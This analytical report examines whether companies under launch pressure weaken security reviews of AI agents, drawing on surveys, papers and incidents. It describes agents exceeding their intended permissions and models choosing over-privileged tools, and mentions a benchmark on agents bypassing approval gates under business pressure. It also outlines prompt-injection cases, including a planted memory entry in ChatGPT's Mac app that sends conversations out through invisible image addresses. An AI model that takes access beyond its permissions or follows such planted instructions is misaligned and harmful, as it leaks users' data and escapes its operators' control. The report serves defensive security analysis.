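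The study attributes the gap in the first row to poor communication, which leaves business leaders unaware of what their own companies have deployed. That is possible, especially where staff use AI without permission. But the study compares two groups drawn from many industries, not pairs of colleagues, so the security professionals may have worked at companies that adopted AI earlier. A year before, slightly more business leaders (17%) than security leaders (13%) reported AI in production.

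ITPro's *CEOs and CISOs at odds over the benefits of generative AI* reports a survey by the technology company NTT Data in which 45% of CISOs had negative feelings about adopting generative AI, while 67% of chief executives planned significant investments in it. The two figures come from different questions, and a CISO who dislikes the technology may still approve a well-designed project. The survey also found that 54% of CISOs thought their company's policies on responsibility for AI were unclear, compared with 20% of chief executives, which is more useful for predicting delays. A review can drag on after the testing is done if nobody knows who has the authority to accept the residual risk and end the review.

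Senior people may also see less need for a review. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports a survey of 1,878 IT and security practitioners that the Ponemon Institute ran for the software company OpenText. Among the most senior respondents, 65% said their organisation had tools or processes to respond to data leaks and prompt injections that result from misuse. Only 35% of staff and technicians said the same. Technicians may know better whether a tool works, though executives may know about tools that technicians have never used.

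Because of this difference in beliefs, two people who weigh money and risk in the same way could disagree widely about how long to delay. In the earlier example, an incident would cost $20 million, waiting costs $150,000 a week, and the company bears the whole loss. A CISO who expects the review to prevent $1.2 million of loss would accept a delay of up to eight weeks. A chief executive who thinks the existing safeguards already stop most attacks might expect the review to cut the chance of an incident by only one percentage point, worth $200,000, and would therefore accept a delay of no more than about nine days. Showing the chief executive a successful attack on the agent might narrow this disagreement more than urging patience would.

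Whether a delay is accepted also depends on who has the power to decide. In Steffen's survey, 47.4% named the CISO as the person who approves AI deployments, and another 35.5% named the chief information or technology officer. In Aikido Security's survey, respondents most often said that executive leadership decides on risky releases (35%) and that security leadership is held accountable (29%). Where the security team was accountable, it had made the decision alone in only 34% of cases. The two surveys covered different respondents and different decisions, but they suggest that a company could have a CISO who formally approves every agent and an executive who decides what happens when the CISO objects.

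### How long a delay would they accept?

None of these surveys asked leaders how many weeks of delay they would accept, or the most they would pay for a delay. No public survey seems to have asked both security and business leaders such a question about threat modelling, so the size of the gap between the two groups is unknown.

An older survey by PagerDuty, which sells incident-management software, comes fairly close to addressing this question. It covered 100 senior technology executives at large American companies, according to MSP Channel's *Security concerns slow AI adoption*. While 51% thought they should adopt generative AI only after the right guidelines were in place, 46% thought they risked falling behind unless they adopted it as quickly as possible, regardless of guidelines. With 100 respondents, the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. The executives also didn't have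 to consider how long the guidelines would take, and someone happy to wait two weeks might not wait six months.

Plans to spend more on AI don't show that leaders are unwilling to accept a delay. CIO Dive describes technology leaders as "unwilling to sacrifice speed", citing data from the consultancy EY in which 95% of executives expected investment in AI to rise over the next year. But a company can spend more on agents and still wait longer to deploy each one, and some of the new money might pay for reviewers. Most of Steffen's respondents were raising their budgets and reporting delays at the same time.

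When Steffen asked IT and security leaders what they most wanted from better data security and governance for AI, 47.4% chose lower costs for manual audits and compliance, 24.3% chose faster revenue from new products, and 17.8% chose preventing damage to the brand from leaks or biased outputs. This suggests that many of these leaders dislike the labour of a review more than the lost time. Because each respondent could choose only one outcome, the survey can't show how much the labour or lost time would have to fall before they accepted a longer review.

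Aikido Security asked how often leaders would test their systems in an ideal world. About a quarter (26%) chose every release and 43% chose at least quarterly. Security leaders were more likely than engineering leaders to choose every release, though the report doesn't say by how much. Because the question was about an ideal world, the answers leave out the money and time that testing takes. According to the same report, an average penetration test takes 2.6 weeks and costs about €25,000. A team that releases every week and tests every release would spend €1.3 million a year, and each release would have to wait more than two weeks for its results. Some leaders who chose every release would surely choose less frequent testing at that price. Automated tests, which Aikido sells, might be much cheaper.

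Customers can show that they would accept a delay by refusing to buy. Okta's *Survey* (2026) covered 150 IT and security decision-makers in January 2026, and 98% said they would consider controls on AI agents when renewing their software contracts. Only 17%, about 26 people, called the controls a significant requirement. Another 59% said the controls would have a strong positive influence and 22% a moderate one, but buyers in either group might renew without them. Okta sells identity and access management software, and the controls it had in mind included a standard that it promotes. The answers therefore concern a product feature, which a supplier could add without finishing its security review.

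A better survey would describe the same refund agent to both groups, including how much the tests would lower the chance of a serious incident and what each week of waiting would cost. Researchers could vary the length and cost of the delay at random and record who agreed to wait. Since everyone would have the same estimate of the risk, any remaining gap between the groups would be less likely to come from different beliefs about existing safeguards. Even this survey would probably overstate willingness to wait, because respondents' answers wouldn't affect their bonuses. A company's own records might be more reliable, if they show how much time the security team asked for and how much it got.

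### How companies can be both too fast and too slow

Most leaders say both that AI is moving too fast for security and that security slows it down. In the Economist Enterprise study, 90% of executives said their own companies' agents were moving too fast for security. Cybersecurity Dive reports that about two-thirds of the 3,500 IT and business leaders surveyed by the compliance company Vanta said their use of agents was outpacing their understanding of the technology. But in Okta's survey, 69% said security concerns were slowing their adoption of agents, and the shares were higher in the Protegrity and Apono surveys.

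The 90% figure comes from business executives, while most of the reports of delay come from IT and security staff. This is slightly surprising, since one might expect security teams to complain about speed and business leaders about delay. The two groups may be using different standards. AAP reports that 88% of those business executives thought agents brought new kinds of risk that existing controls weren't designed to manage, so by "too fast" they may mean faster than companies can introduce new controls. An IT leader who reports a delay is probably comparing the launch with the project plan.

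The questions also cover different numbers of projects. One delayed project is enough for a leader to agree that reviews have delayed AI projects. If a company has 20 projects and each has an independent 8% chance of a delay, the chance that at least one is late is

1 − 0.92^20 ≈ 0.81

If every company were like this one, about 81% could truthfully report a delay, close to Steffen's 82.9%, even though 92% of their projects would have gone ahead on time. A company that reported a delay could also have launched several of its on-time projects before anyone reviewed them. Real delays aren't independent, since one overworked reviewer can hold up several projects at once, but counting companies instead of projects still makes delays look more common.

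The same shortage of reviewers can justify both the CISO's complaint that reviews are delaying projects and the chief executive's complaint that agents are arriving too fast. Suppose the retailer's security team can review two agents a month, and departments propose three. After a year, 12 of the 36 proposed agents are still waiting, and a department joining the queue would wait about six months. If half of the waiting departments launch without a review, the company has six unreviewed agents in use and six late ones. Raising the team's capacity to three reviews a month would stop the queue from growing, whereas telling the team to be stricter would lengthen it and probably tempt more departments to skip review.

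## What happens to the review when the launch date does not move?

A company that refuses to move its launch date can still hold a security review, but it has to compromise on that review. The security team may finish the review after launch, grant the agent access without having time to check it, or rely on a person to catch the agent's mistakes as they happen. Surveys and interviews from 2026 contain evidence of all three, though they rarely show that a launch date was the cause.

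### A process on paper

The most encouraging figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, in which 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% in 2025. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey had 804 respondents from 92 countries, including executives, academics and public officials. Chance can't explain a 27-point rise in a sample that large, although a change in who answered might explain part of it. The rise is evidence that competition isn't simply abolishing reviews.

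A company can have a process and still launch an agent before completing it. The World Economic Forum asked whether companies had a process for AI tools in general, not how many tools had gone through it. The 64% combines 40% that reassess their tools periodically with 24% that assess them only once. At the remaining companies, about a third of the total, any review happens after launch or not at all.

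Some processes are probably mostly paperwork. IT Brief Australia reports that only 29% of organisations in a survey of CISOs by the research firm IANS had done adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system. Staff may also be unaware of the process their leaders describe. When the security training organisation SANS asked both groups the same question, 50% of leaders but only 36% of practitioners reported a formal programme for managing AI risk.

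### Access that nobody takes back

Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) draws on a survey of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all at organisations using or piloting AI. Delinea, which commissioned the survey, sells software that controls who and what can log in to a company's systems. Ninety per cent of respondents said their organisation presses security teams to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation. Only about a fifth of respondents called the pressure strong. Roughly 70% reported milder pressure, which could be as little as a colleague asking why approval takes so long.

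The report gives more specific figures on standing access, which lets an agent use a system at any time. A stricter arrangement grants access for one task and then withdraws it. In the survey, 68% said security teams under operational pressure often accept standing access for agents and other automated accounts. Although 73% agreed that standing access increases risk, 74% said they needed it to keep systems running. If everyone answered both questions, at least 47% must have agreed with both statements.

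In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 74% of 228 IT and security professionals said agents often receive more access than they need. One likely reason is that companies let agents use accounts made for someone else. Of the respondents, 43% used shared service accounts and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. If the retailer's refund agent logs in as a senior clerk, it can do everything the clerk can, including things no threat model considered.

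The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that 53% of organisations have had agents exceed their intended permissions. An agent can usually do only what its credentials allow, so most of these organisations had probably granted more access than they meant to. The chief executive of Zenity, the security company that paid for the survey, called such violations routine for nine in ten organisations. His figure is well above the reported 53%, apparently because he counted everyone except the 8% who answered "never".

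*SkillScope* (2026) examined actual permissions and found a lower figure for agent "skills", packages of instructions and code that people share so that an agent can do a new task. It confirmed excess permissions in 6,590 of the 68,312 skills it analysed, or 9.6%. The two figures measure different things, since a skill with no excess permissions can run inside an agent that has access to everything, and "often" in a survey reflects respondents' impressions.

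Unneeded access matters more for an agent than for a person, who may never use most of the access they have. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 models in 544 scenarios, in which an agent could choose between a tool with more privilege than the task required and a less privileged one. Six of the 11 models chose the more privileged tool in over 30% of cases.

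### Exceptions without an end date

Fewer than a third of Delinea's respondents said their organisation consistently enforces security requirements when they conflict with speed. About a quarter said it grants exceptions case by case, and another quarter said it temporarily disables controls or gives standing access. Around 11% said people bypass the controls with unapproved tools.

An exception can be a proper way to accept risk, for example when the head of customer service signs a statement that the refund agent will run for two weeks without an output filter and explains why. Exceptions become a habit when nobody expects them to end on time. Gerald Auger, one of the security specialists Delinea interviewed, said that in his experience people never switch temporarily disabled controls back on.

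A security team that grants three exceptions a month, each lasting 90 days, will have about nine open at any time. If the exceptions have no end date, the team will have 36 open after a year, and hardly anyone will remember what the first ones were for. If exceptions expire automatically, somebody has to request them again, but an expiry will occasionally break an agent that people rely on.

Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio describes a similar drift in Zorz's article. Companies don't know what a new agent should be allowed to do, he says, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that restrict access, and he gives no figures. His claim is still plausible, because once an agent has done useful work for three months, someone would complain about the loss of any of its permissions.

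### Nobody in charge

An exception also needs someone with the authority to grant it. In a survey of over 300 security professionals that Zeltser ran with Sounil Yu, the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report*). One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't settled who was accountable.

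Respondents at organisations that hadn't settled who was accountable for AI security were about twice as likely as those whose CISO was accountable to report no dedicated control for any of their AI systems. Zeltser takes this as a sign that these organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. That is reasonable, but the group is small, and a company that has barely started with AI would naturally lack both an owner and controls. Appointing an owner wouldn't by itself produce the controls.

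Ownership of individual agents is even less consistent. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey with Zenity, only 15% of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In the Alliance's survey on access, 28% said the security team leads on agents' identity and access, 21% said engineering and 19% said IT. Different teams can reasonably lead at different companies, but a problem arises when security, engineering and IT at the same company each assume that another team checked the agent.

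Companies are equally unsure who is responsible for harm. In the *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) by ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, 28% of respondents would hold the board or executives responsible if an AI system caused serious harm, 13% named the CISO, and 20% didn't know. A product manager with a launch date to meet can more easily go ahead if nobody has the job of refusing.

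### Agents that security staff find later

The review can't cover agents that security staff don't know about. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 82% of 418 IT and security professionals had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, 41% more than once. The title slightly overstates this result, since those agents had already been found. 68% were highly confident they could see which agents they had, so many of these confident respondents must also have discovered agents they hadn't known about.

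In the survey that Zenity paid for, 54% of respondents reported between one and 100 unsanctioned agents. That range is too wide to be of much use, because it covers both one engineer's experiment and a hundred agents connected to customer data. Delinea found that 53% regularly encounter unsanctioned AI tools or agents in company systems. These vendors all sell ways to find or control agents, but their results are similar enough that the problem is probably common.

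OpenClaw, the assistant from the earlier threat model, shows how quickly unapproved use of agents can arise. Delinea cites a count by the security company Censys that found OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet grew from 1,000 to 21,000 in one week in early 2026. It also cites a Trend Micro report that employees at one in five organisations had installed OpenClaw without approval. An accountant can copy one command from a web page and start an agent that runs under their own name. As Auger points out, network staff then can't tell the accountant's actions from the agent's.

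Most of these people want to finish their own work sooner rather than meet a launch date. A slow review can still encourage them. In Delinea's survey, 11% of respondents said people bypass controls when security conflicts with speed, which is direct but modest evidence of this.

### Approval without reading

A company that has no time to test an agent thoroughly can have a person approve its actions instead. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 ask users for approval while the agent is running. The retailer's overloaded clerk illustrates the weakness of this approach, and evidence from people who supervise coding agents now does too.

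*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands, reading files that contain secrets, or connecting to outside services. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among the less careful code reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

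A developer who reads every line of an agent's finished code may still approve the commands it runs while writing that code without checking them. This is a serious gap because a command that copies a password file to the internet leaves no trace in the code. Only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

In the whole sample, 64% of developers often skipped close review for at least one of the seven types of action, but the share for any single type was lower, from 21% for reading secrets to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, for example if the agent only wanted to open a public manual. If every type had the lowest rate, 21%, and skipping one type were independent of skipping another, 81% of developers would have skipped at least one. The actual figure is lower, so the skipped reviews must be concentrated among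 developers who skip them for several types of action. A company might do more good by finding those developers than by sending everyone a reminder.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Wu and colleagues suspected this was because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

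*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. The researchers found that scrutiny varies with trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the consequences of the action, and time pressure. They also warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because a person who keeps approving requests may just be tired. They cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions and explicitly approved most of those that went too far.

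### How much of this comes from commercial pressure?

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026). One of them, a full-stack developer with four years' experience, said that "many executives are really pushing it too much without understanding the problems". He added that people were putting AI-written code into production and creating more risk. This is one man's view of coding assistants, and it doesn't show how many executives behave this way.

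In the same study, Bappy and colleagues found that developers can neglect security even without a launch date or pressure from executives or customers. After the interviews, 14 of the developers did a programming task with an AI assistant while researchers watched. Although they had just been discussing security, none mentioned it in their first prompt, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. One participant said he wouldn't have been satisfied with the same result in his real job, so the setting may have made people less careful.

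Excess permissions are also much older than the rush to deploy agents. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. Those companies weren't all racing a competitor, but it is easier to grant a program every permission once than to work out which ones it needs and fix it each time it breaks.

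Delinea asked what most prevented organisations from reducing standing access for agents and other automated accounts. The most common answer was worries about performance or reliability (25%), followed by business expectations for speed (18%). Although Delinea's report is about pressure, most respondents chose an obstacle other than speed. The top two answers can overlap, since a team with another month might have solved the reliability problem.

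The developer surveys can't separate these causes either. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid panel, and asked about habits, not deadlines. Their screening was unusually strict, discarding nearly two-thirds of 583 submissions as incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. That makes the answers more believable, but they still aren't evidence about employers. Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues reported that time pressure affects scrutiny, but a developer can be short of time because of a launch, a backlog or family commitments.

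A more convincing study would compare agents within the same companies, some with a publicly announced launch date and some without. If, after adjusting for complexity, the agents with announced dates had more unused permissions, more open exceptions and fewer completed tests, the date would be a plausible cause. Companies already have most of the records needed for this comparison.

### Making only some agents wait

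A company can shorten the queue without weakening the important reviews by sorting agents into risk tiers. Many already do something similar for individual actions. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, 53% said agents act alone on low-risk tasks while humans review the riskier ones.

Suppose the retailer sorts three proposed agents by who can put text in front of them, what they can reach, and whether anybody can undo their mistakes:

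| Agent | Who can influence it | What it can do | Tier | What happens before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting-room agent | Employees | Book and cancel rooms | Low | Short checklist |
| Contract assistant | Employees, and suppliers whose documents it reads | Answer questions about contracts, with no power to change or send anything | Medium | Tests on a small set of documents; the rest wait |
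| Refund agent | Anyone with an email address | Read customer accounts and pay out money | High | Full threat model and tests with hostile emails |

These ratings depend on how each agent is set up. The meeting-room agent is low-risk only if it doesn't read invitations, which outsiders can send. The contract assistant might belong in the top tier. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives assistants that search a company's private documents a high priority, because the documents are confidential and can contain hidden instructions. If the chat window loads images from the web, hidden instructions in a supplier's contract could make the assistant leak data through an image address, as in the OpenClaw example. The medium rating is defensible if the company blocks that route and starts with documents that would do little harm if leaked.

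This can save a lot of review time. The retailer from the earlier example receives 36 proposals a year and can review 24. If 12 are as simple as the meeting-room agent, the team has just enough capacity to review the other 24, and the queue stops growing. This calculation ignores the time the checklists take.

A product team in a hurry will want its agent in the low tier. It can get the agent there by describing it vaguely, or by splitting it in two, so that one agent reads customers' emails and passes notes to another that pays refunds. Each looks harmless on its own review form. The security team should therefore assign the tier itself and rate connected agents as one system. It could also pick a low-tier agent at random every few months and review it fully, to find out how often agents are wrongly placed in that tier.

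### Reviewing a design once

Teams can also save time by reusing a standard design that has already been reviewed. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describes designs that teams adopted to manage risk. Six teams gave their agents read-only access, three ran them in sandboxes or simulated environments, and one put a layer of software between its agents and the live systems. Each would make a good pre-approved design because the restriction lies outside the model and is easy to describe, though the paper doesn't present them that way.

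If the first full review of a read-only design takes six weeks, and checking that another agent matches it takes two days, four such agents need about seven weeks of review work instead of 24. For experiments, Delinea's specialists suggest a separate environment with public or artificial data, where employees can try things without touching live systems. They admit this won't satisfy the accountant, who wants an agent connected to the real accounts.

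The approval covers only the design that the reviewers saw. A team may add a single email tool to a read-only agent and still use the old approval, even though the agent is no longer read-only. Software can catch this by comparing the agent's actual permissions with the approved list and refusing to start the agent if it has any extras. Agents built on a standard design also share its flaws, so if the reviewers missed a way out of the sandbox, every one of those agents has it.

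Even a sound restriction may not hold everywhere. *Measuring Agents in Production* reports that one team still found permissions challenging, because agents can get round configured limits when tools or documents have conflicting permissions. A reviewer should test the design on the company's real document store, where folder permissions set over many years may conflict.

### Starting with less

About four in five leaders in Steffen's survey reported a reduced-scope launch. This has an advantage over launching with broad access and trimming it later, which requires someone in security to take access away from a working agent. Nandakumara says this rarely happens. When an agent starts with narrow access, the person who wants more has to ask for it, and usually will.

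A narrow launch means withholding access the agent doesn't yet need. If a refund agent is only supposed to draft replies in March, it shouldn't have a login for the payment system that month.

The agent's scope can grow back in small steps. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the tools that agents connect to, describes how new features request more permissions while nobody removes those of discontinued features. The retailer might add order history in April, address changes in May and small refunds in June, each of which seems too minor for a review. By July the agent would have all the powers in the original plan, without the hostile-email tests that were due in February. The retailer can prevent this by writing down in February which test it must finish before granting each permission.

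### Deciding in advance what counts as a pass

A release threshold is a result the agent must achieve before launch. Setting it early matters because people judge results differently once the launch date is close. Two failures in 300 tests would worry most reviewers in January, but they can dismiss the same failures as bad luck on 27 February, when the launch has been announced.

The threshold should be based on harm, not on whether the model obeys a malicious email. For the refund agent, the threshold might be that across 300 varied hostile emails, no payment goes to a new card and none exceeds £50 without approval.

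Zero failures still doesn't prove that the rate is zero. If the tests are independent, a common rule puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 / n

where n is the number of tests. With 300 tests that is 1%, so a thousand similar emails could still produce ten bad payments. Real attackers also change their emails when the first ones fail, which the formula ignores. The payment system's own limits have to cover the rest.

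A determined team can get past a threshold without changing it by repeating the test until the agent passes, because the agent's behaviour varies between runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 tests without a failure. If the team can run all 300 tests ten times and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Reviewers should therefore count every attempt, and use new test emails after each fix so that the team can't tune the agent to the old ones.

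There is little evidence on how well companies keep to such thresholds. The nearest research concerns AI agents that do the release work themselves. In the benchmark *Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026), agents prepare a model for delivery under ordinary business pressure, such as a deadline, an instruction from someone senior, or money already spent. Its purpose is to make the case for approval gates that the agent can't bypass. The same protection would be worthwhile against people, because the threshold isn't binding if a product manager can switch on refunds without the test result.

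### Letting software draw up the threat model

Automated threat modelling could save the most time if it worked. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes a diagram of an agent system and produces a list of threats and remedies. The tool adds an "A" category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Several vision-language models examine the diagram separately, then a language model compares their answers and writes the final threat model.

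Bandara and colleagues automatically generated about 1,200 records, consisting of system diagrams with threats and remedies attached. They trained the vision models on two-thirds of the records and split the rest equally between validation and testing. Training took 27 minutes on rented hardware, so a company could afford to repeat it for its own systems.

The paper's evaluation is thin. It shows how the models' error fell during training and gives examples of their answers before and after. In one example, a model that had found only prompt injection before training also found corrupted context and unsafe tool use afterwards. But the error on the validation records was up to three times that on the training records, and Bandara and colleagues acknowledge signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and may do worse on new ones.

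The ASTRIDE paper concludes that the tool "significantly improves the accuracy of threat identification" and reduces dependence on experts. Yet it gives no accuracy figure for the test records, no count of false alarms, and no measured comparison with human reviewers. A few good examples show that the tool can produce a plausible threat model, but they don't show that it will find the threat that matters in the retailer's system. Aviv and colleagues could tell what their automated STRIDE tool had missed only because they had a catalogue to compare its output with.

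The tool also relies on the analyst's diagram of the system, so it can't find an attack route that the analyst left out. People still have to draw the system accurately and judge how much each harm would hurt the business, which may be the slowest part of the work.

A generated list of threats could be a valuable first draft for a small security team. But if the company files twenty pages of generated threats as its "threat model" and nobody checks them, it has avoided the review. A reviewer could roughly judge how useful the tool is in an afternoon by giving it the OpenClaw diagram and seeing whether it finds the route through Telegram's image links.

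## Does review before launch prevent more harm than repair afterwards?

A company that postpones its security review expects to repair any serious flaw before it does much damage. The case for reviewing first assumes that reviewers can find serious flaws before launch, that flaws cost less to fix then, and that the harm done before a later repair would be large or irreversible. The evidence that threat modelling finds serious weaknesses is fairly good, though it comes mainly from an ordinary computer network rather than from AI agents. The evidence that early fixes are cheaper is poor. The harm depends heavily on what an agent can do, so a company may be right to delay one agent and launch another.

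### Can reviewers find serious flaws in time?

The most useful field study of threat modelling, *The Battle for New York* (2018), predates today's agents. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues taught the technique to staff at New York City Cyber Command, which had not used it before and which defends the computer systems of a city government with more than 300,000 employees. Twenty-five people, about 37% of Cyber Command's workforce, completed the study between June and November 2017.

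Each participant took a one-hour class on Center of Gravity, a method from nineteenth-century military strategy, and later had a one-hour session to apply it to their own job. Participants identify the one asset that everything else depends on, work out what it needs to function, and ask what could take those things away. They then list the threats that could exploit each weakness and write a defence plan. On average this took 37 minutes.

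The 25 plans contained 147 measures. Participants said a third of the measures were new to the organisation and nearly another third improved an existing defence. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the plans would address the threats in them, but only 16 had enough detail for staff to start work at once. After 30 days, 21 participants said they had implemented at least one of their measures.

After 120 days, Stevens and colleagues examined the records of three of the new defences:

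- Staff had installed 1,331 sensors on machines that nobody was monitoring. The sensors picked up 541 separate intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical.
- Eighty accounts now required a second proof of identity at login. Attackers failed at that step on five accounts with special privileges.
- In a 24-hour trial, 17 outside researchers looked for weaknesses in a public web service. They found three that the organisation hadn't known about, and staff fixed them.

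This is a good result for a few hours of each person's time, but the study had no comparison group. Twenty-five volunteers who spent those hours discussing security in some other way might also have asked for more sensors and a safer login. The engineer in charge of the sensors said that each of the 541 intrusion attempts could have led to a successful attack or an outage, but nobody knows how many would have, so they can't be counted as 541 prevented breaches.

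The study is also awkward evidence for reviewing before launch, because the city's systems were already running. It shows that threat modelling can find important gaps, but a manager who wants to postpone a review could fairly point out that the threat modelling did some good even after launch.

Much of the evidence about agents comes from analysing attacks after they happened. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* links each of eleven real attacks to the security principles that the product violated. In one attack, a malicious web page or document planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. The app then sent all of the user's later conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text.

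An analyst who checked who could write to the memory and which servers the app could contact would plausibly have found this route. But it is much easier to know what to check once the attack is public. A fairer test would give reviewers agents with hidden flaws and count the flaws they found and the false alarms they raised.

### Is an early fix cheaper?

Many software engineers believe that a mistake becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it goes unnoticed. The idea dates from 1976, when programmers still used punched cards. A widely copied chart shows the cost of fixing a requirements mistake rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, when users check the system before delivery.

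*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined the belief that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. It traced nearly every citation of this belief to a 1981 book by the engineer Barry Boehm and related works. One later paper listed nine sources of evidence for the belief, but only one rested on real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

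Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The typical project had six people and lasted two months. Developers had logged when each mistake arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. These are the median times per mistake:

| When the mistake arose | Earliest check | Latest check |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
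| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Coding | 10 minutes | 16 minutes |

Only the threefold rise for planning mistakes was statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence for the effect, which they defined as a very large increase. Their figures are compatible with a modest increase, since the median is higher at the latest check in every row, but a rise from 10 minutes to 16 is far smaller than a 40-fold rise.

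The data stop before customers received the software, whereas a postponed review would take place afterwards. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep increases even before delivery, so their own data should have shown one. That is a good argument against the old chart, but their data still don't include the cost of repairs after release. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM have reported that on large projects such repairs cost more than 100 times as much as early ones, but they didn't provide the supporting data.

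The study has other limits. Menzies and colleagues didn't consider how severe each mistake was, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation. Every project also used the same development process, designed to catch problems early. Two of the paper's four authors work for the institute that developed the process.

Repairing the retailer's refund agent may take little more work later than earlier. A developer who adds a £50 limit to the payment system does about the same work in February as in April. A flaw in the basic design can be harder to fix later. If six agents share one login and several departments have built their routines around the agents, separating their access means changing all six without interrupting anyone's work. Menzies and colleagues accept that delay may still make repairs harder in systems with a complex architecture.

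Waiting for review can be justified even if a repair costs the same before and after launch. The earlier comparison between the cost of waiting and the loss it prevents left out repair costs, and waiting was still worthwhile in some cases. When repair costs are equal, the case for waiting depends on how much damage the agent would do before it was repaired.

### OpenClaw's rapid spread

OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the threat modelling example, spread so quickly in early 2026 that repairs would have had trouble keeping up. Censys counted the installations that strangers could reach over the internet, but its count doesn't show how many were broken into or how much harm followed.

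The count also doesn't show whether anyone had reviewed these installations. A review by the project before it released the software could have mattered, as could one by each user's employer before the agent got access to company files. Where staff installed OpenClaw without approval, the employer probably hadn't reviewed that use. But a stricter launch review might have made no difference in those cases, because the staff bypassed the process.

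A threat model would very plausibly have revealed the exposure, because the analyst has to diagram everyone who can contact the agent, and "anyone on the internet" is hard to overlook next to a program that can run commands. Van hamme and colleagues worked from the software's features, and a company could have done a similar exercise before connecting the agent to anything valuable.

If the exposure came from a default setting, the project was in the best position to prevent it. A safer default protects every new installation, but because the software runs on users' own computers, a later fix helps only those who install it. Someone who set up an assistant in five minutes and forgot about it may never install the fix.

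Add-ons are harder to review in advance. OpenClaw users can get them from a service called ClawHub, and the agent has to follow the instructions that come with them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares this with a web page that loads outside code. The website's owner decides which code the page may load, and the browser can usually identify its source. But an agent often picks up new instructions during a task, and nobody can easily tell who wrote them.

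A reviewer can predict that somebody will write a malicious add-on, but can't examine it before it exists. The threat model could still lead to a useful rule, such as allowing only add-ons from an approved list, or keeping any agent with add-ons away from customer records.

### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's account.

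The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that somebody had tampered with. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials. By then the attackers had learned what he was responsible for and whom he worked with. In September, they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and invited him to interviews at a fake company. He had a video call with the supposed chief executive, and the interviewers then asked him to download a coding test that contained malware.

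On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs the wallets' transactions. They took 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

No repair team could have responded that fast. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, or 45%, had been frozen or intercepted, according to Constantin. That is a large share for a theft of this kind, but it leaves around $3.45 billion. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. It has also rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn*). These repairs may prevent another theft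 but won't recover the money.

Little is publicly known about whether or how Binance reviewed the AI tool before its engineers used it. The theft doesn't prove that Binance skipped a review, because a well-reviewed tool can still be useful to an attacker who has taken over a legitimate user's computer. It is also unclear whether the tool was an agent that could carry out actions or something simpler.

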